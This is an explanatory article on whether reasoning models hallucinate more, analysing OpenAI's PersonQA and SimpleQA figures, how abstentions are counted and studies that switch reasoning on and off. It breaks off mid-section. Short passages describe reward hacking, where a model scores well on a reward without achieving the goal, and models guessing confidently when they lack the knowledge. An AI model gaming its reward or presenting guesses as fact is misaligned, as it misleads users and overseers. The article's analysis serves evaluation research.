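# Hallucination and overconfidence of reasoning models where answers cannot be checked

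## Reasoning models and the answers that can be checked

A language model is a computer program that continues text. In the first stage of training, called pretraining, its developers train it on a very large body of writing to predict which token (a word or a piece of a word) is likely to come next. It answers a question by producing a continuation one token at a time. It does not look anything up unless it is connected to a search engine or a database.

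A reasoning model is a language model trained to write a long chain of intermediate reasoning before its answer. This intermediate text, called the reasoning trace, often resembles rough work. *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) includes a trace in which a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek works on an equation with nested square roots. The model squares both sides, reaches a fourth-degree equation, writes "Wait, wait. Wait." and starts again from the beginning.

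Reasoning models are far better than their predecessors at mathematics and programming, but their record on plain facts is mixed. *Are Reasoning Models More Prone to Hallucination?* (Yao, Liu et al., 2025) starts from two seemingly conflicting reports. DeepSeek reported that its reasoning model R1 did better than before on a test of short factual questions, while OpenAI reported that its model o3 hallucinated, or stated falsehoods as fact, more often than the earlier o1. One possible cause is the training, which relies heavily on problems whose answers a program can check.

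### Three ways to train a reasoning model

After pretraining, developers train models to reason, and Yao and colleagues group their methods into three types. The simplest to describe is reinforcement learning alone. The model attempts a problem many times, each attempt gets a score, and an update makes the high-scoring attempts more likely.

DeepSeek built a model called R1-Zero this way. Guo and colleagues gave it problems in mathematics, programming and logic, and told it to put its reasoning between one pair of markers and its answer between another. They drew 16 responses to each question. A program compared the final answer with the known one or, for code, ran the response against test cases. The reward had two equally weighted parts, one for a correct answer and one for keeping to the format. Each response's advantage, which sets how strongly the update favours it, is its reward minus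 the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. Suppose all 16 responses keep to the format. If 4 are right, each of those gets an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. If all 16 are right or all 16 are wrong, every advantage is zero.

This reward does not grade the reasoning, so a trace that reaches the right number through a lucky mistake is reinforced as strongly as a sound one.

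The method worked very well on problems whose answers can be checked. On a 2024 American high-school mathematics competition, R1-Zero's accuracy rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training. Its traces also grew longer, although length was not a training goal. But the traces mixed English and Chinese and were hard to read, and the model did less well at writing and open factual questions.

To fix this, Guo and colleagues at DeepSeek collected thousands of examples of readable, conversational reasoning and trained R1 to imitate them before reinforcement learning began. Further rounds of imitation and reinforcement learning followed. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (Hu, Gu and colleagues, 2026) calls this combination the dominant recipe.

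The remaining route is distillation, in which developers train a model, usually a smaller one, to reproduce the reasoning traces of a stronger reasoning model. The trained model goes through no reinforcement learning itself. This is a cheap way to produce a model that reasons at length, and the DeepSeek and Qwen families both include small models made this way.

Developers also train models on problems whose answers cannot be checked exactly. For general requests, Guo and colleagues used reward models, which are language models adapted to score responses, and trained the one for helpfulness on 66,000 pairs of better and worse answers. They used these preference-based scores only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in R1's final stage, because longer use could let the model learn to score well without answering well. *Soft-SVeRL* (2026) describes using a second language model where no exact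 checker exists, either to give a yes-or-no verdict or to award partial credit using a checklist of requirements. Still, Yao and colleagues describe the reasoning stage as relying mainly on mathematics, logic and code.

### What a checker can settle

A checker is a procedure that decides whether an answer is right without trusting its author. Examples are a unit test, which runs code and compares the result with the expected one, and a program that verifies proofs. A verifiable domain is a kind of task with a reliable checker that takes few resources to run. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards is training that rewards a model when a checker accepts its final answer. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, notes that the scores in this training come from checkers and external tools instead of people or models of people's preferences. *The Hitchhiker's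 Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists mathematics, code, formal logic and games as verifiable domains, along with factual questions, which a database lookup can check.

That last entry suggests that the line between checkable and uncheckable answers is blurred. An AI system's report on an experiment with a new training method might contain a theorem with a computer-checked proof, the date of an earlier result, an accuracy figure, and a paragraph on why the method worked. All four would appear in the same even prose, but what it takes to check them differs greatly.

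Theorems are the best case for reasoning models, which in 2026 are proving major results that software can check. Quanta Magazine reported in September that 10,000 AI agents had found a singularity in the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow, with a proof checked in the programming language Lean. In November, the mathematician Levent Alpöge released an AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis that runs to 17 million lines of Lean. Software can check this proof without anyone having to read it all. *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) records the checks from the day of release, including one in which an independently written checker accepted the whole exported proof in under 28 minutes.

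Even so, one part of the check required human judgment. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certifies four things: the code compiles, the proof is valid, the theorem proved is the intended formal statement, and that statement expresses the Riemann hypothesis. Software can check the first three. The fourth depends on experts in Lean and number theory who had vetted the statement, a few lines long, in a public library of mathematics.

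A date is also easy to check if a record of it exists. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, asked a leading open model for the birthday of Adam Kalai, the paper's first author, and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong. But matching an answer to a record can still require judgment. Yao and colleagues cite a quiz question about which country the Malaysian town of Limbang splits in two, for which the answer key has "Abode of Peace", another name for Brunei. A program that compares strings of letters would mark "Brunei" wrong. They therefore used an AI judge, a language model that grades another model's output, which is more flexible than such a program but less independent.

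Suppose the report gives an accuracy of 78% for the new method, and the logs of the experiment survive. The figure can be checked, but somebody has to find the right run among what may be dozens, and then the right metric within it. Searching the logs for "78" is not enough, because the number may belong to a different run. Reporting a real number for the wrong experiment, metric or run is misattribution. *Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards* (2026) calls a search like this a one-sided check. Failing it is evidence of an error, but passing it shows only that the check found none of the faults it looks for. If someone has deleted the logs, the only check left is to run the experiment again.

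The explanation is much harder to check. Suppose the report claims that the method worked because it made the model pay more attention to rare words. The logs don't show whether this is true. To test it, a researcher would have to remove the relevant component, repeat the runs with different random starting points, and rule out simpler explanations such as a longer training time. Each of those experiments takes about as much work as the original. Their results would make the explanation more or less probable, but no program could accept or reject it. Wei gives an everyday example in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law*. Anyone can propose a diet of bison and broccoli in a sentence, but finding out whether it benefits the general population would take years.

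Wei's essay also divides checkability into five properties, and a task can have some without the others. A task suits training when everyone agrees on what a good solution is, checking is fast, many solutions can be checked at once, the result closely reflects the solution's quality, and solutions can be ranked rather than just passed or failed. The theorem has nearly all of these properties, while the explanation arguably has none. Preparation can also make a task easier to check. With an answer key, checking a competition problem only requires comparing answers, and with a good set of test cases, a programmer can check code without reading it. Well-kept experiment logs make a report's numbers easier to check, but they help much less with its explanations.

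A check that is easy to run is not necessarily reliable. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a collection of practical lessons from reinforcement learning, warns that a model can exploit a reward even when a program computes it, because passing the check is not the same as achieving the goal. In mathematics the difference is small. But when a model answers questions by searching documents, developers often score the response by its word overlap with a reference answer, and that score can reward the wrong passage.

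### What counts as a hallucination

A hallucination is a statement that a model presents as fact but that is false or unsupported by anything available to the model. Researchers do not agree on what the word means. In an example from *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2025), a model reads a passage stating that Sherlock Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street. When asked where Holmes lives, the model replies that he is fictional and has no real address. Someone who studies summaries would call this a hallucination because it contradicts the passage, while someone who studies factual questions would call it true.

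Liu and colleagues conclude that one must name the reference before counting hallucinations. The reference may be a document, a database, the state of a web page or a record of past actions. Each claim in a response is true, false or unknown relative to the reference, and the response contains a hallucination if at least one claim is false. In one of their examples, a model summarises an article on a company's earnings. It gets the revenue right but writes that the company exceeded analysts' expectations, when according to the article it missed them. In an experiment report, this combination of a correct number and a wrong conclusion is the error to worry about.

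Under their definition, a claim of unknown status is not automatically a hallucination. The broader wording above includes unsupported claims, even true ones, as research on summaries has long done. This matters for explanations, because a report that asserts a cause no experiment tested misleads the reader about the evidence even if the cause is correct.

The words "presented as fact" also exclude errors expressed with uncertainty. Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026) argue in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* that only confident errors should count, because readers are alerted by "I am not sure, but maybe" but not by a flat assertion. They found that only 35% of 91 recent papers on hallucination defined it as a confident or plausible error. Of 24 authors they surveyed, 23 thought researchers should distinguish confident errors from expressed uncertainty, but only 4 said their own work had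 done so.

Hallucination differs from three similar faults. One is a calculation error, which starts from the right figures and goes wrong in a step, so anyone who repeats the calculation can find it, whereas a hallucinated figure has no calculation behind it. The distinction is not always clear. Kalai and colleagues count it as a hallucination when a model miscounts the Ds in "DEEPSEEK", which others might call bad arithmetic.

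*The MASK Benchmark* (2025), a test of honesty in language models, defines lying as making a statement that differs from what one believes, with the intent that the receiver accept it as true. A wrong answer is therefore not necessarily a lie, even if the model contained the correct information. Kim and colleagues found many questions that a model got wrong in one wording and right in another. They compare these errors to the mistake people make when asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark. People tend to answer "two" without lying, even though they know that it was Noah.

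Overconfidence is the amount by which a model's average confidence exceeds its average accuracy, so it describes a set of answers rather than any single one. A model that states 90% confidence on each of 100 answers and gets 70 right is overconfident by 20 percentage points. Its 30 wrong answers are not necessarily all hallucinations, because the model expressed some doubt about each, though too little.

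### The worry in four steps

With these terms the worry about reasoning models can be put as an argument:

1. Training rewards a reasoning model for final answers that pass a checker.
2. This makes the model answer when it should abstain, that is, decline because it lacks the knowledge or information.
3. Fluent reasoning makes readers accept the answers.
4. In reports of experiments, nothing else catches the mistake.

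Each step is an empirical claim that needs its own kind of evidence. The first is about what developers do, and documents such as DeepSeek's account of R1 bear on it. The second has a plausible mechanism, since Kalai and colleagues point out that an exam with no penalty for wrong answers favours guessing over leaving a blank. Whether the training has this effect still has to be measured, ideally on the same model before and after. The third needs experiments in which people or AI judges see right and wrong answers, some with reasoning attached and some without. The fourth needs someone to check AI-written reports against the logs, count the mismatches, and find out how many of them reviewers had already noticed.

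The steps can also fail separately. A model might abstain as often as it should but, in the rare cases when it is wrong, give an argument whose flaws no reader notices. Or it might guess constantly but write so unconvincingly that every reader checks its answers.

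## What a hallucination rate counts, and what o3's doubled rate shows

The best-known evidence that reasoning models hallucinate more is a small table in the system card for o3 and o4-mini, two reasoning models released in April 2025 (OpenAI, 2025). A system card is a document in which a developer describes a new model and its safety tests. The table gives results for two tests made up of factual questions. On PersonQA, which asks about people, the earlier model o1 had an accuracy of 47% and a hallucination rate of 16%, compared with 59% and 33% for o3 and 36% and 48% for the smaller o4-mini. On SimpleQA, which covers general knowledge, accuracy and hallucination rate were 47% and 44% for o1, 49% and 51% for o3, and 20% and 79% for o4-mini.

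OpenAI had expected o4-mini to do badly, because smaller models have less world knowledge. The gap between o1 and o3 was harder to explain. OpenAI observed that o3 "tends to make more claims overall", and so makes more accurate claims and more false ones, but said that more research was needed to explain this.

The press was less cautious. TechRadar's *ChatGPT is getting smarter, but its hallucinations are spiraling* called the SimpleQA figures "a full-blown identity crisis". In *OpenAI o3 and o4-mini System Card*, a blog post named after the document, the programmer Simon Willison (2025) found the rise from 16% to 33% interesting but doubted that it deserved "dozens of headlines". Whether he was right depends on what the percentages measure.

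### What the two tests ask

OpenAI researchers built and published SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short questions, each with a single undisputed answer (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024, *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models*). One question is which American television station the Canadian reality series *To Serve and Protect* first appeared on (KVOS-TV). One person wrote each question and its answer, a second person answered it independently, and the question stayed in the set only if the two answers agreed.

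The writers also had to make the questions hard, so they tried each one on four OpenAI models, mostly versions of GPT-4, and kept it only if at least one got it wrong. o3's 51% rate on these questions therefore doesn't measure how often it tells ordinary users something false.

An AI judge marks each response as correct, incorrect or not attempted. Wei and colleagues give the example of a question about which Dutch player scored from open play against Argentina at the 2022 World Cup, where the answer is Wout Weghorst. "I don't know" counts as not attempted. A response that names Weghorst but adds "I think van Dijk scored, but I am not totally sure" counts as incorrect, because it contradicts the reference answer. Kim and colleagues, who want to use "hallucination" only for confident errors, would not count that response as one.

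Much less is public about PersonQA. OpenAI describes it as a set of questions and publicly available facts about people, and OpenAI's *Deep Research System Card* (2025) adds that the facts fall into 18 categories. Willison could find no further details. An outsider can't calculate a margin of error without knowing how many questions there are or how OpenAI chose them.

In both tests the models had to answer from memory. When OpenAI later let o3 browse the web, it got 95.4% of SimpleQA questions right and 4.6% wrong. The April figures therefore measure both how much a model remembers and how often it answers when it doesn't remember.

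### The missing percentages

On PersonQA, o1's accuracy and hallucination rate add up to 63%, leaving 37% of the questions unaccounted for. For o3, the remainder is only 8%. These remaining questions are probably abstentions, which would mean that o3 abstained far less often than o1.

The system card does not make clear whether the hallucination rate is a share of attempted questions. OpenAI defines the rate there only as "how often the model hallucinated", and describes both tests as measuring accuracy on attempted answers. But if accuracy and the hallucination rate were both shares of attempted questions, they should add up to 100%, and for o1 they fall well short.

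For SimpleQA, other documents support reading the hallucination rate as the share of all questions that a model answers incorrectly. Wei and colleagues tested o1-mini, a small early reasoning model, and found 8.1% of its responses correct, 63.4% incorrect and 28.5% not attempted. OpenAI (2024) reports a hallucination rate of 60% for the same model and test in the o1 system card. That is much closer to the 63.4% of all questions that o1-mini got wrong than to the 89% of attempted questions it got wrong. Kalai and colleagues later published a SimpleQA table for o4-mini in which accuracy, errors and abstentions total 100%, and they equate the error rate with the rate of hallucination.

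The case is weaker for PersonQA. OpenAI reports it next to SimpleQA under the same labels, and the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) defines the rate for both tests by whether the model answered incorrectly. But the remainder could include some partial answers, such as two of a person's three children. If the PersonQA rate were instead a share of attempted questions, the rise would be steeper, from 9% of all questions answered incorrectly for o1 to 29% for o3.

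There is therefore good evidence that the remainder is abstentions on SimpleQA, and the same is probably true of PersonQA, though this is unconfirmed. The table treats the remainder as abstentions for both tests. All figures are percentages except those in the last column, which are percentage points.

| Test and model | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Wrong, of attempted | Wrong, of those not answered correctly | Right minus wrong |
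|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PersonQA, o1 | 47 | 16 | 37 | 25 | 30 | 31 |
| PersonQA, o3 | 59 | 33 | 8 | 36 | 80 | 26 |
| PersonQA, o4-mini | 36 | 48 | 16 | 57 | 75 | −12 |
| SimpleQA, o1 | 47 | 44 | 9 | 48 | 83 | 3 |
| SimpleQA, o3 | 49 | 51 | 0 | 51 | 100 | −2 |
| SimpleQA, o4-mini | 20 | 79 | 1 | 80 | 99 | −59 |

### Three denominators

OpenAI's hallucination rate is the share of all questions that a model answers wrongly, and it roughly doubled from 16% for o1 to 33% for o3. This is the right rate for estimating how many false statements a model will produce over a fixed list of questions.

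Someone who already has an answer from the model wants to know how likely that answer is to be wrong. The relevant rate is the share of attempted questions answered wrongly, which excludes abstentions. This rate rises from 25% to 36%, which is a real deterioration but well short of a doubling.

The largest change from o1 to o3 appears among the questions that each model did not answer correctly. o1 gave a wrong answer to 30% of these and abstained on the rest, while o3 gave a wrong answer to 80%. This rate shows how a model responds when it lacks the right answer. On PersonQA, o3 has the highest rate by this measure, but o4-mini has the highest when the rate is calculated over all questions or only attempted ones.

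Out of every hundred questions, o3 abstained on 29 fewer than o1, and got 12 more right and 17 more wrong. If o3 repeated all of o1's right and wrong answers and also tried 29 questions on which o1 had abstained, it was right on 41% of those extra questions, while o1 was right on 75% of the questions it answered. This fits OpenAI's remark about o3 making more claims overall. But the totals can't prove that this is what happened, because o3 may also have lost some facts that o1 had and gained others.

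Whether the exchange was a bad one depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. Wei and colleagues suggest giving one point for a right answer, nothing for an abstention and a penalty for a wrong answer. On PersonQA, o3 gives 12 more right answers and 17 more wrong ones than o1 per hundred questions, so they tie when the penalty is about 0.71 points (12 divided by 17). With a smaller penalty, o3 scores higher. With a penalty of one point, o1 leads, but only by 31 to 26. With a penalty of nine points, a model must be right on more than 90% of its attempts to score above zero, and o1 gets −97 per hundred questions while o3 gets −238.

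Wei and colleagues also report an F-score, which is the harmonic mean of the share of all questions answered correctly and the share of attempted questions answered correctly. On the PersonQA figures, o3 would score about 61 and o1 about 58, so o3 would look better than o1 by F-score but much worse by hallucination rate. Wei and colleagues warn that the F-score can still reward guessing.

### A score with a penalty built in

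Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, a benchmark from the testing company Artificial Analysis, fix the penalty at one point. They put 6,000 questions from fields such as law, health and software engineering to models without web access, and told them to answer only if confident. An AI judge then sorted the responses into correct (*c*), partially correct (*p*), incorrect (*i*) and abstained (*a*). The net score, called the Omniscience Index, is

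Omniscience Index = 100 × (*c* − *i*) / (*c* + *p* + *i* + *a*)

and runs from −100 to 100. The hallucination rate is

Hallucination rate = *i* / (*p* + *i* + *a*)

which is a share of the questions not answered fully correctly. By this definition o3's rate on PersonQA would be 80%, more than twice the figure that made the headlines.

The Index rewards a model for answering when it is more likely to be right than wrong, and for abstaining otherwise. A model that abstains on every question scores 0. Jackson and colleagues acknowledge this as a limitation, since such a model would have ranked fourth among the 36 they tested, only three of which scored above zero. A model that answers every question and gets half of them wrong also scores 0, so the score does not distinguish a model that never answers from one that is wrong half the time.

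The hallucination rate separates these two models completely, at 0% and 100%, but it takes no account of how much a model knows. A model that gets 90 questions right and 10 wrong without ever abstaining has a hallucination rate of 100%. Another that gets 10 right and 45 wrong and abstains on 45 has a rate of only 50%, although it gives more than four times as many false answers. The Index sensibly ranks the first model higher, with scores of 80 and −35.

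The rate can even rise when a model improves. o1 abstained on 37 of every hundred PersonQA questions. If it had learned the answers to 20 of those, it would still have given 16 wrong answers, but the denominator would have fallen from 53 to 33, raising its hallucination rate from 30% to 48%. Comparing hallucination rates calculated this way therefore also requires the accuracy figures.

### How firm the doubling is

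The doubling also depends on which version of o1 is the baseline. When OpenAI launched o1 in December 2024, it reported that the model answered 55% of PersonQA questions correctly and 20% incorrectly. By April 2025 the figures were 47% and 16%. OpenAI notes that its comparison figures come from the latest versions of its live models and may differ from those at launch. o3's rate of 33% is about two thirds higher than the launch version's 20%.

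The figures for o4-mini changed even more. In April, OpenAI reported that o4-mini answered 48% of all PersonQA questions wrongly. In August, the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* gave 36%, with no change in accuracy and no explanation. This 12-point change for one model is not much smaller than the 17-point gap between o1 and o3. SimpleQA results also changed. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) gives o3 54% right and 46% wrong, where the April card had 49% and 51%. The new error rate for o3 is only two points above o1's April figure of 44%, and OpenAI did not list a new figure for o1.

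Some of the answers marked wrong may also have been right. OpenAI reported that some accurate responses from deep research, a web-browsing research tool built on an early version of o3, had counted as hallucinations on PersonQA because the reference answers were out of date. For example, the tool might correctly name more of a well-known person's children than the test set listed. OpenAI did not say how often this happened, or whether it affected o3 without browsing.

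All this supports Willison's doubt about the size of the increase. It is more certain that o3 has a higher hallucination rate than o1 on PersonQA, since o3's 33% is well above either figure for o1.

### Comparisons with models that do not reason at length

Even a well-established doubling from o1 to o3 would not show that reasoning causes hallucination, because both are reasoning models that OpenAI trained with large-scale reinforcement learning. The increase must come from some difference between them, such as the training data or the amount and kind of reinforcement learning. Testing the effect of reasoning itself requires a comparison with a non-reasoning model.

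The system card for o1 does this, and there the reasoning model gave fewer wrong answers. On PersonQA, o1 got 55% right and 20% wrong, against 50% and 30% for GPT-4o, which is not a reasoning model. On SimpleQA, o1 got 47% right and 44% wrong, against 38% and 61% for GPT-4o. Among the small models, o1-mini got 27% of PersonQA wrong and GPT-4o-mini got 52% wrong. But o1-mini also got fewer questions right, so its lower rate comes from abstaining more often. OpenAI's *Introducing SimpleQA* had already noted that the o1 models declined to answer more often, and suggested that they may use their reasoning to recognise when they don't know.

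SimpleQA probably puts GPT-4o at a disadvantage, however, because its questions were selected from ones that GPT-4 models had got wrong. Whether PersonQA has a similar bias is unknown.

The GPT-4.5 system card (OpenAI, 2025) lists GPT-4o at 28% right and 52% wrong on PersonQA, which is probably a copying error. The o1 card gives exactly these figures for GPT-4o-mini, and two days before the GPT-4.5 card, OpenAI had again published 50% right and 30% wrong for GPT-4o. GPT-4o gave more wrong answers than o1 with either pair of figures, though the gap is much larger with those in the GPT-4.5 card.

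GPT-4.5 is a very large model that does not reason at length. It answered 78% of all PersonQA questions correctly and 19% incorrectly, while o1, in the same table, answered 55% correctly and 20% incorrectly. Of the questions each model attempted, GPT-4.5 got 20% wrong and o1 got 27% wrong. Of the questions each model did not answer correctly, GPT-4.5 gave a wrong answer to 86% and o1 to only 44%. GPT-4.5 almost never abstained, but it rarely needed to because it could answer most questions correctly. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-4.5* also reports fewer wrong answers for GPT-4.5 than for o1 on SimpleQA, at 37.1% of all questions against 44%.

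The doubling brought o3's hallucination rate on PersonQA back to roughly that of GPT-4o, an older model that did not reason at length. Of all questions, o3 got 33% wrong and GPT-4o 30%. Of the questions each model attempted, o3 got about 36% wrong and GPT-4o about 38%.

The gap between o3's hallucination rate and GPT-4o's is much wider in long answers than on PersonQA. For the GPT-5 system card, OpenAI had models write detailed responses, then used o3 to list the factual claims in each and other copies of o3 to check them on the web. The hallucination rate here is the share of claims that are false. In biographies written without browsing, it was 24.2% for o3 and 5.6% for GPT-4o. On two sets of questions about objects and concepts, it was 7.9% and 5.9% for o3 and about 1% for GPT-4o. But gpt-5-thinking, the reasoning model that succeeded o3, got only 3.7% of its claims wrong in the biographies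 and between 1% and 1.5% on the other two sets. OpenAI also trained that model to reason through reinforcement learning, so such training does not have to produce rates as high as o3's.

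## Comparisons of models with and without reasoning on factual questions

OpenAI's figures compare models that differ in size, age and training data, so they can't isolate the effect of reasoning. Two other kinds of comparison come closer to isolating it. A before-and-after comparison tests a reasoning model against the model its developers started from. An on-and-off comparison gives one model the same questions with its reasoning trace enabled and disabled.

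Reasoning training can change what a model remembers and how readily it guesses, and only a comparison of the model before and after training measures these changes. Turning off the reasoning trace shows what the written reasoning contributes in a model that has already learned to rely on it.

### Before and after training

Yao and colleagues compared twelve reasoning models with non-reasoning counterparts on SimpleQA and on TriviaQA, an easier set of 17,944 quiz questions. TriviaQA normally comes with Wikipedia passages, but they withheld these so that the models had to answer from memory. The table gives the percentage of questions answered correctly, first by the non-reasoning model and then by the reasoning model.

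| Training | Counterpart | Reasoning model | SimpleQA | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation, then reinforcement learning | DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek-R1 | 23.8 → 28.5 | 76.8 → 79.0 |
| | Qwen3-32B, reasoning off | Qwen3-32B | 5.8 → 6.7 | 61.1 → 65.1 |
| | GLM-4-9B | GLM-4-Z1-9B | 3.5 → 4.5 | 48.2 → 50.6 |
| | GLM-4-32B-Base | GLM-4-Z1-32B | 8.4 → 9.0 | 68.1 → 70.8 |
| Reinforcement learning alone | MiMo-7B-Base | MiMo-7B-RL-Zero | 4.9 → 1.8 | 45.4 → 15.5 |
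| | Qwen2.5-7B | DeepMath-Zero | 5.3 → 5.9 | 54.5 → 34.4 |
| | Qwen2.5-32B | DAPO-Qwen-32B | 9.7 → 5.9 | 64.1 → 58.5 |
| Distillation | Qwen2.5-14B | R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 5.1 → 5.2 | 64.3 → 58.6 |
| | Qwen2.5-32B | R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 9.7 → 7.4 | 64.1 → 63.0 |
| | LLaMA-3.1-8B | R1-Distill-LLaMA-8B | 7.2 → 3.9 | 63.2 → 47.2 |
| | LLaMA-3.3-70B | R1-Distill-LLaMA-70B | 21.9 → 16.9 | 74.1 → 75.2 |
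| | Qwen3-14B-Base | Qwen3-14B | 7.8 → 5.2 | 60.6 → 62.3 |

The results differed clearly by training method. All four models trained by imitation and then reinforcement learning improved on both tests. Reinforcement learning alone lowered scores the most, and MiMo-7B gave about two thirds fewer correct answers on TriviaQA. The distilled models had mixed results, but each one's average across the two tests fell by 0.4 to 9.6 points.

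Some of these differences are so small that they could easily be due to chance. For example, GLM-4-Z1-32B's gain of 0.6 points on SimpleQA amounts to about 26 of the 4,326 questions. The gains of two to four points on TriviaQA are more reliable because that test has many more questions.

Yao and colleagues also did not always compare a reasoning model with the model it was trained from. Running the base model behind R1 was too expensive, so they used DeepSeek-V3, a finished chat model built on the same base. For GLM-4-9B they also had to use a chat model, and for Qwen3-32B they turned reasoning off. Of the four models that improved, only GLM-4-Z1-32B was compared with its base model.

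A bigger problem is that the study measures only accuracy, so it can't separate wrong answers from abstentions. MiMo-7B's missing 30 points on TriviaQA could be false statements, admissions of ignorance, or responses that never reached an answer. Higher accuracy also doesn't necessarily mean fewer false statements, as o3's results on PersonQA show. R1's rise from 23.8% to 28.5% is therefore evidence that it produces more correct facts than V3, but not that it hallucinates less.

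### Why two studies disagree about DeepSeek-R1

*The Hallucination Dilemma* (Li and Ng, 2025) found the opposite for R1. It compared six pairs of models, including R1 and V3, and found much higher hallucination rates after reinforcement learning or training on long reasoning traces.

Four of Li and Ng's six reasoning models are distilled, and Yao and colleagues also found a decline for distilled models. The two papers disagree about R1, probably because of the tests they used. Li and Ng used TruthfulQA, HalluQA and HaluEval, none of which mainly measures recall of obscure facts. TruthfulQA consists of questions that invite popular misconceptions, and a version of GPT-3 trained for the purpose judges whether the model's written answers are truthful. HalluQA is a Chinese test that works in much the same way, with GPT-4 as the judge. In the part of HaluEval that Li and Ng used, the model has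 to choose the correct one of two candidate answers to a question, and the hallucination rate is the share of wrong choices.

R1 could therefore answer more questions about prize-winners and dates correctly than V3 and still repeat more misconceptions. Differences in how abstentions are scored may widen the gap. TruthfulQA counts a noncommittal reply as truthful, while an accuracy score counts it as a failure. If training made R1 answer questions on which V3 had hedged, R1 would score better on SimpleQA and worse on TruthfulQA without either study being wrong.

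Hedging can't explain the HaluEval result, because the model has to choose between two answers. Li and Ng examined 200 HaluEval questions that V3 got right and R1 got wrong, and traced most of the errors to incorrect reasoning steps. But their sample included no questions that V3 got wrong, so it can't show how many of V3's mistakes R1's reasoning corrected.

Hu and colleagues say it is still debated whether models with the full training sequence hallucinate more. Comparing R1 with V3 can settle this only if right answers, wrong answers and abstentions are counted for both models on the same questions.

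### One model with reasoning on and off

Zhao, Hooi and Ng (2025), in *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet*, did count all three outcomes. They tested six models that can answer with or without a reasoning trace, using 800 SimpleQA questions and the 824 questions in FRAMES. FRAMES questions require combining facts, for example to work out which Pink Floyd album came out in the year Picasso died. The models had no web access, and most prompts included an instruction to answer only if sure.

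Each cell in the table gives the percentage with reasoning off, then with reasoning on. The abstentions and the last column can be calculated from the right and wrong answers.

| Test and model | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Wrong, of attempted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA, GPT-5 | 20.1 → 41.4 | 24.5 → 14.9 | 55.4 → 43.7 | 55 → 26 |
| SimpleQA, GPT-5 mini | 15.0 → 22.1 | 82.4 → 40.6 | 2.6 → 37.3 | 85 → 65 |
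| SimpleQA, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 12.6 → 22.4 | 29.1 → 48.1 | 58.3 → 29.5 | 70 → 68 |
| SimpleQA, Claude Sonnet 4 | 23.0 → 25.9 | 37.5 → 46.3 | 39.5 → 27.8 | 62 → 64 |
| SimpleQA, Qwen3-8B | 3.8 → 3.3 | 77.1 → 30.0 | 19.1 → 66.7 | 95 → 90 |
| SimpleQA, Qwen3-14B | 4.0 → 3.4 | 48.6 → 33.1 | 47.4 → 63.5 | 92 → 91 |
| FRAMES, GPT-5 | 14.6 → 64.9 | 10.4 → 15.4 | 75.0 → 19.7 | 42 → 19 |
| FRAMES, GPT-5 mini | 22.0 → 47.1 | 61.9 → 30.8 | 16.1 → 22.1 | 74 → 40 |
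| FRAMES, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 16.9 → 32.8 | 25.1 → 25.9 | 58.0 → 41.3 | 60 → 44 |
| FRAMES, Claude Sonnet 4 | 50.4 → 52.8 | 42.0 → 37.1 | 7.6 → 10.1 | 45 → 41 |
| FRAMES, Qwen3-8B | 8.3 → 17.0 | 64.3 → 37.4 | 27.4 → 45.6 | 89 → 69 |
| FRAMES, Qwen3-14B | 8.6 → 18.3 | 37.0 → 34.1 | 54.4 → 47.6 | 81 → 65 |

With reasoning on, the share of all questions answered wrongly fell in eight of the twelve comparisons, and the share of attempted questions answered wrongly fell in eleven. The one exception on the second measure is Claude Sonnet 4 on SimpleQA, where the share rose by only two points. The prompts in that comparison also differed, since Zhao and colleagues told the model with reasoning on that it must use all of its thinking tokens.

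In these tests, answers given after reasoning were generally at least as reliable as those given without it. In all four cases where wrong answers became more common overall, the model also abstained less often. Gemini 2.5 Flash is the clearest example. It attempted 42% of SimpleQA questions without reasoning and 71% with it. About 70% of its attempts were wrong either way, so it gave more wrong answers overall when it reasoned.

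The small Qwen models, by contrast, abstained more often on SimpleQA when they used reasoning. Qwen3-8B, for example, abstained on two thirds of the questions with reasoning and a fifth without it. The small Qwen models did not get more questions right. On FRAMES, where a model can work towards an answer from facts it has, all six models got more questions right with reasoning.

The prompt can affect a model's rate of wrong answers more than reasoning does. With reasoning on, Zhao and colleagues found that Qwen3-8B got 30% of all SimpleQA questions wrong when told to answer only if sure, and over 90% wrong without that instruction. The instruction lowered the rate by about 60 points, while turning reasoning on had lowered it by 47.

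The University of Hong Kong found a similar pattern when it ranked models. Claude 4 Opus scored 73 for factual reliability with reasoning on and 64 with it off, and ByteDance's Doubao 1.5 Pro scored 60 and 57. But with reasoning on, both models scored four points lower on a separate measure of faithfulness to the user's instructions and material.

None of these tests shows how a model would have done if its developers had never trained it to reason. GPT-5 with almost no reasoning got 20% of SimpleQA right, whereas OpenAI had reported 38% for the older GPT-4o. Part of that gap must come from the cautious prompt, but a model trained to think before answering may also be unusually poor at answering without thinking first. If so, comparing the same model with reasoning on and off overstates how much reasoning helps.

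### More thinking time

Zhao and colleagues tested whether more reasoning helps further in 14 reasoning models. They controlled the amount of reasoning with an effort setting in some models and a token budget in others. For the rest, they added the word "Wait" whenever the model was about to stop reasoning.

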